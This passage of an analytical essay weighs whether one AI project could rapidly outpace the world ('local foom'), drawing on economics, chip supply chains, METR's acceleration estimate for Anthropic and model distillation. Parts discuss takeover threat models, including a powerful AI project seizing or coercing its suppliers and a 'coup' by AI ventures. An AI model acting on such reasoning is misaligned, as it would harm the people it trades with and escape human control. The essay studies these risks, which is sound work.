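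One objection is that selection on brains may have been much stronger in the later period, which would hide diminishing returns. Yudkowsky replies that this effect is limited, because a mutation that raises fitness by 3% has only about a 6% chance of spreading through a population, and smaller improvements have a smaller chance still. If later changes to the brain had brought tiny benefits, most would have disappeared.

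The objection closest to Hanson's view is that humans got ahead by learning to share knowledge, a step that can happen only once. Yudkowsky answers that people may be barely over that threshold, since they still can't transfer a whole skill from one mind to another. He concedes that the first 1% of sharing might be worth more than all the rest. The evidence from evolution seems to rule out the idea that every gain in intelligence requires an exponential increase in hardware. But large language models have improved partly by using many times more computing power in each generation, so the evidence from brains may not apply to the AI that companies are building.

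In another 2008 post, Yudkowsky argued that a self-improving system should either stall or take off, with very little in between. A compiler that optimises its own code gets faster once and then stops improving. Eurisko, an early AI program that could modify its own rules, improved a little and then stopped finding useful changes. A commenter objected that repeated work on one problem, such as making faster chips, brings only logarithmic returns, and that Yudkowsky had ignored anything that might slow the process. Yudkowsky asked what, apart from diminishing returns, could slow it, and why the AI wouldn't remove that obstacle. A shortage of computing power is one plausible answer, and an AI couldn't remove it by thinking alone.

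### Whether the gains would stay in one place

High returns would not by themselves put one project far ahead. Yudkowsky notes that even if knowledge helps to produce more knowledge, the leading country doesn't keep moving further ahead of the others, because knowledge crosses borders. China was growing at about 8% a year and Australia at 3%, since China could easily import what others had already worked out. Early humans, by contrast, pulled far ahead of chimpanzees because no useful mutation ever crossed from one species to the other.

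The question is whether AI projects are more like countries or species. Yudkowsky expected them to be more like species, mainly because he thought returns would be so large that a seven-day lead could become too large to close. He also thought AI designs were too different for one system to use another's improvements, though he acknowledged that open-source chess programs had progressed faster by sharing theirs. That example and Hanson's arguments persuaded him that a shared takeoff was "not completely unthinkable".

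Developments since then support both sides. The leading language models have the same basic architecture, so an idea that works in one will often work in another. But the companies that build them publish much less about their methods than they used to.

Hanson and Yudkowsky reached this disagreement early, in comments they include in their book. Yudkowsky wanted to add "recursivity" to Hanson's list of what separates winners from losers. He meant how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its further work, and he thought this explained why human brains took over and Engelbart's team didn't. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood the term, and that he didn't see why AIs would build on past wins any more than human teams with good tools would.

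### When it pays to make instead of buy

If suppliers hold a project back, it can try vertical integration. Coase's *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) gives the standard account of when that is profitable. Econlib's article *Ronald H. Coase* traces his question about why firms exist to Lenin's plan to run the Russian economy as one big factory. Economists said the plan was unworkable, yet large American firms seemed to be doing something similar.

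His answer was that using the market costs something. Buyers have to find out the relevant prices, negotiate a separate contract for each exchange, and specify long in advance what they will want from a supplier. A firm replaces many of these contracts with one, under which an employee agrees to follow instructions within certain limits. But management has costs too, so a firm grows until organising one more transaction inside it costs as much as leaving it to the market or to another firm.

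Suppose, with invented figures, that a part costs $100 from a specialist, plus $10 to find the supplier and agree terms. Making it in-house costs $105, because the firm has less practice, plus $15 for management. Buying is cheaper, at $110 against $120. If AI managers who share information perfectly cut the management cost to $3, making the part costs $108 and the firm should produce it in-house. But if AI negotiators also cut the cost of dealing with suppliers to $2, buying costs $102 and the firm should go back to the specialist. Coase noticed that the telephone also had both effects, making it easier to run a large firm and to trade with other firms. Lower coordination costs therefore don't prove that one project would absorb its suppliers, although a project that wanted secrecy or speed might do so even when buying would be cheaper.

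Hanson doubts that a project could manage such growth. In the post that *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* criticises, he says the new system would have to be extremely good at handling its own "now-enormous internal coordination problems". Yudkowsky is less worried about coordination. He thinks people in large groups work against one another because evolution gave them selfish goals, and that the parts of an AI need not share them.

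Specialisation also has causes that have nothing to do with human limits. Cedar grows only in some places, and copying an engineer does not produce another factory. An AI that was better than everyone at everything might still trade. As long as its computing power was limited, it would do better to use that power where its lead was greatest and buy the rest, which economists call comparative advantage. Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee the AI's trading partners a good price, however.

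Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that this way of thinking misleads economists about future AI systems that could found and run companies, do research and operate robots without supervision. He says economists have separate intuitions for labour and capital, and neither would hold for such systems. Labour doesn't become worthless when more workers arrive, because they find new things to do, while a product usually gets cheaper when factories make more of it. An AI worker would have both properties. Each one would produce enough to cover its cost, and making it would lower the cost of the next, so the market would never reach equilibrium. To illustrate how fast this loop might run, Byrnes cites a kind of bacterium that can double in a day using sunlight and common materials.

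Commenters answered that economists are used to markets that keep growing, and that electricity, chips and the difficulty of running large organisations would still limit growth. Byrnes replied that if one producer became bloated, others would undercut it. His reply reasonably defends explosive growth, but it does little to support *local* foom because it describes an industry with many competing firms.

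Yudkowsky's point about force is more damaging to the pencil argument. Economics courses teach that trading is better than isolation, he says, but for a party with enough power, "killing people and taking their stuff" may be better still. A project that depends on its suppliers has good reason not to attack them, but only until it can replace them or seize what they own. Hanson expects some AI ventures to suffer the equivalent of a coup, but thinks humans as a whole would do fine if each venture were only a small part of the world. Yudkowsky doubts that, because AIs that traded improvements with one another could not install those improvements in human brains, and might have little reason to include people in the trade.

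## What the evidence shows about knowledge, chips and speed-ups inside laboratories

An AI project would need its suppliers until it could do their work itself, and whether it could do that depends partly on whether it could learn what they know. Hayek thought nobody could bring an economy's knowledge together in one place, but he was thinking of a planning board working from statistics. Two economists have since asked whether his argument still holds if the planner has a very capable AI.

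### Whether AI can gather what people know

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig model a headquarters and two local managers, such as the head office of a café chain and the people who run two of its cafés. The three parties first agree who will own the shops and ovens. Each then puts in effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood wants to eat. Finally, they divide the proceeds using the Shapley value, which gives each party the average amount it would add across every order in which the three could join the business. A manager who owns the café could earn something even without head office, so ownership raises the manager's share and the incentive to put in effort.

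Two numbers then matter. The first, λ, is the factor by which effort becomes more productive when head office runs the cafés together. The second, α, is how productive a manager's effort would be without head office, as a fraction of its value with head office. If an extra hour of a manager's effort is worth v when head office helps with that one café, the part of the manager's reward that depends on ownership is

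- λv/6 if head office owns everything
- v/6 + αv/2 if the manager owns the café

The first is larger when λ > 1 + 3α. If a manager working alone would be 20% as productive, the threshold is 1.6. Head office always has more incentive to invest when it is the owner, so in the model central ownership certainly produces more above the threshold and may also produce more below it.

Hayek's objection adds the assumption that an oven is useless without knowledge only the local manager has. If the manager can't pass this knowledge on, head office gains nothing by owning the oven, and taking ownership away from the manager weakens the manager's incentive, so managers should own the ovens. But if AI can record what the manager knows, the knowledge and the oven can move to head office together, and the earlier condition applies again.

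Head office also has to be able to use what it receives. With N cafés, of which it can keep track of only K, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

Suppose there are 100 cafés, α is 0.2 and λ is 1.5 (invented figures). Central ownership is sure to win only if head office can keep track of at least 81 cafés. If it could keep track of only 50, λ would have to be above 2.4. AI therefore favours central control in two ways, by making knowledge transferable and by raising K, the number of cafés head office can keep track of.

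Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and local managers with less to decide. They point out that these changes began in retailing long ago. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to instruct each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers began deciding what each store stocked. Between 1977 and 2007, the share of American retail sales and jobs belonging to single-shop businesses fell from roughly a half to a third.

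This is good evidence that decisions can move to the centre, but much weaker evidence that production knowledge can. Walmart may know how many pencils each store will sell next week, but it still buys them from people who know how to make them. The AI in the model would also be as useful to a steelmaker's headquarters as to an AI laboratory's, and an economy of fewer, larger firms that still trade with one another would fit all the predictions. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also acknowledge that centralisation can weaken people's incentive to learn. If local managers stopped learning, head office's knowledge would go out of date.

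Thinking Machines, an AI company led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, sides with Hayek. In *The Future Worth Building Is Human* (2026), the company cites him for the view that central planning fails because productive knowledge is tacit, local and fleeting, however intelligent the planner is. It expects a centralised AI to run into the same problem. One of its examples is a shopkeeper rearranging the items and prices on display, which is a weak example because Walmart took that sort of decision away from its store managers. A more relevant example is Toyota, which in 2014 put expert craftsmen back on an automated production line so that people would know enough to teach the machines, though this was one company's decision from well before today's AI. Thinking Machines sells tools for customising AI models, so it has a commercial interest in knowledge staying local.

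The company concedes that chess and mathematics need no dispersed knowledge. Their goals are easy to state and no relevant information is hidden, so AI can advance quickly in both without human participation. It therefore matters a great deal whether AI research is more like mathematics or running a shop.

Tom Reed argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that automating it would not be enough, because AI gets good only at what it can practise. Programming is a special case because the text online is the work itself, whereas for most other jobs the text is about the work. Learning from that is like learning chess from commentary without ever seeing a game. A more efficient learning method wouldn't help if nobody has recorded the relevant data. Simulation wouldn't help either, because a laboratory without access to the real task can't tell whether its model is improving. Even in programming,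 Reed notes, human maintainers would reject almost half the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a well-known test. And some facts, such as whether customers will want a new product, don't exist until someone offers it to them. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

One objection is that an AI could leave the laboratory with little knowledge and learn very quickly outside. Reed answers that researchers couldn't develop such an AI without a varied set of real problems to test it on. This seems the weakest part of his case, since AI companies already have customers who bring them real problems every day. He also allows that a company could get the data by recreating parts of the economy or by taking over one industry after another. That would be slow and expensive, but one company could do it. His argument is therefore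 stronger against a sudden takeoff inside a data centre than against one firm eventually taking over the economy.

### One AI chip and its suppliers

Even an AI that had learned everything its suppliers know would still need their factories. The B200, an AI chip that the American company Nvidia announced in 2024, depends on a longer chain of suppliers than the pencil in Read's essay.

Nvidia's engineers designed the chip's 208 billion transistors with software from firms such as Synopsys and Cadence. Nvidia has no chip factory of its own, so TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan, on discs of very pure silicon. Two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu and Sumco, are the largest makers of these discs. To print the finest patterns, TSMC needs extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells. Inside each machine, a laser from the German firm Trumpf hits droplets of molten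 tin about 50,000 times a second. The tin gives off light, and mirrors from another German firm, Zeiss, direct it onto the silicon. (Hayek asked his readers to imagine a new use for tin, and this is one.)

The B200 consists of two pieces of silicon joined together, with eight stacks of fast memory around them. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all such memory. TSMC packages the chip by mounting the silicon and memory close enough together to exchange data quickly. The base under an advanced chip usually contains an insulating film from Ajinomoto, a Japanese food company. The finished chip draws about a kilowatt, so 100,000 of them need about 100 megawatts, excluding cooling.

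Unlike the pencil's supply chain, this one has several steps that only one or a few companies can perform. Read's loggers could have bought their saws from many firms, but a chipmaker that falls out with ASML has no other supplier. An AI project would have fewer suppliers to win over, buy or coerce than Read's long list suggests, but each would be much harder to replace.

TSMC's own experience gives some idea of how hard it is to transfer chipmaking know-how. In 2023 it postponed the start of production at its new Arizona factory from 2024 to 2025, citing a shortage of skilled workers, and sent technicians from Taiwan to help. TSMC already had the designs, procedures and money, but it still had to move people. Production began in late 2024, so the know-how could be transferred once the people moved. An AI project trying to copy TSMC without its cooperation would start with much less.

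The International Energy Agency's November 2026 World Energy Outlook says that delays in connecting to electricity grids and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment are limiting the growth of data centres, according to Asianet Newsable (November 2026), in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. The agency still expects data centres to double their electricity use by 2030, with AI facilities responsible for about three quarters of the increase. This projection is based on governments' stated policies, and better chips will get more computing out of each unit of electricity. But it implies that the hardware base will grow over years, which is hard to reconcile with a project that doubles its physical size every month.

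Anthropic's accounts show what such dependence costs. The company, which makes the Claude models, uses chips designed by Google, Amazon and Nvidia, all manufactured by TSMC. In a securities filing of November 2, 2026, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure (Fortune, November 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...*). Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, and at that rate the commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue. The company can meet them only if its customers spend far more than they do now. Hanson said chipmakers depend on the rest of the economy in the same way. Anthropic also made an operating loss in the quarter and mainly blamed expensive short-term computing contracts, which suggests that suppliers can charge more when capacity is short.

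None of this settles whether a project could pull ahead using chips it already has. Chips last for years, and improving the software that runs on them requires electricity but no new deliveries from ASML. Anthropic also needs a lot of computing power to serve its customers, so the $895 billion doesn't show that it expects software alone to be insufficient.

### A laboratory that speeds itself up

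The best evidence on software comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company. According to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), from the news site Bot Mutiny, they interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

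METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 that score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

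METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Ben Lorica, a data scientist who summarised the findings in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), notes that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which counts against the view that bottlenecks would appear early.

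An overall doubling would mean that the researchers themselves have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Progress comes from more training compute and from better algorithms. If each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, and the contribution from compute hasn't changed, doubling the total from two units to four requires three units from algorithms. Better algorithms require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, as in a simple model Cotra uses, tripling the output with the same computing power takes nine times the work. Allowing for uncertainty, she gets a range of four to nine times, then raises her estimate to about ten because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the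 easy ones.

Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelvefold, fairly close to Cotra's figure. But staff estimates are poor evidence. In its May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR criticised the sample size and framing of the company's staff survey, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Counting lines of code wouldn't settle the question either. One commenter on a post about Anthropic by METR's Thomas Kwa said easier coding let their team test more product ideas, but they found good ones about as often as before.

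If Cotra's estimate is roughly right, it gives both sides of the foom debate some support. Making Anthropic's researchers ten times faster has only doubled the rate of progress, so other inputs are holding the company back a good deal. But the rate still doubled in a year when Anthropic bought all its chips from other companies.

The benchmarks behind the estimate mostly consist of tasks with clear answers. Thinking Machines itself says AI needs least help from dispersed knowledge on such tasks, and Reed expects a laboratory to overfit to them. The doubling may therefore be a poor measure of how fast Claude is getting better at running a factory. It is also relative to Anthropic's own past speed, so it would not give Anthropic a lead if every other laboratory doubled its speed in the same year.

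Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that rival developers could use the confidential details to speed up their own work. Anthropic evidently believes that its knowledge would be useful to rivals, as Hanson would expect. But it is also keeping that knowledge from them, which is what his critics would predict.

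News of an acceleration can also take months to get out. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day in November, says that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research.

### How fast the advances spread

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI (November 2026) found that the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI roughly tie on its benchmark index, although Anthropic's did considerably better on tasks from Epoch's own work. The comparison doesn't cover unreleased models, which would matter most for local foom.

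Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can download and alter the models. The best of these models are Chinese and some months behind the leaders. American companies release them too. In July 2026 Thinking Machines published *Inkling*, a model with 975 billion parameters, though Ana Maria Constantin reported in *Thinking Machines Inkling* (2026) that the company admits it isn't the best available. Open weights spread the product more than the know-how. Someone who downloads a model can use and alter it without being able to make the next one, a little like someone who buys a pencil and sharpens it.

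Distillation is another way to catch up. A developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, which can transfer some of the stronger model's skill without revealing how its makers produced it. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an "industrial scale". In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026), Reuters quoted an unnamed American official who said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. The official's account, if true, is better evidence for Hanson than the other account, because it would mean that gains spread even when their owners object. But it would also mean that the followers depend on the leader and might fall behind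 if they lost access.

A lag measured in months can be misleading when the leader is speeding up. At the old rate of progress, a follower six months behind lacks half a year's worth of improvements. If both companies double their speed, the same six-month lag amounts to a year's worth of improvements at the old rate. At thirty times the old speed, about the limit in Forethought's example, it would amount to fifteen years' worth. Followers would have to keep shortening their lag to stop the gap in capability from growing.

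Laboratories could make that harder by keeping their best models private, since nobody can distil a model they can't query. A company with bills as large as Anthropic's can't keep every model private, because it has to sell one good enough to pay for its chips. But it could sell an older model and give the newest one only to its own researchers. Rivals would then be copying a model that the company no longer used for its own research.
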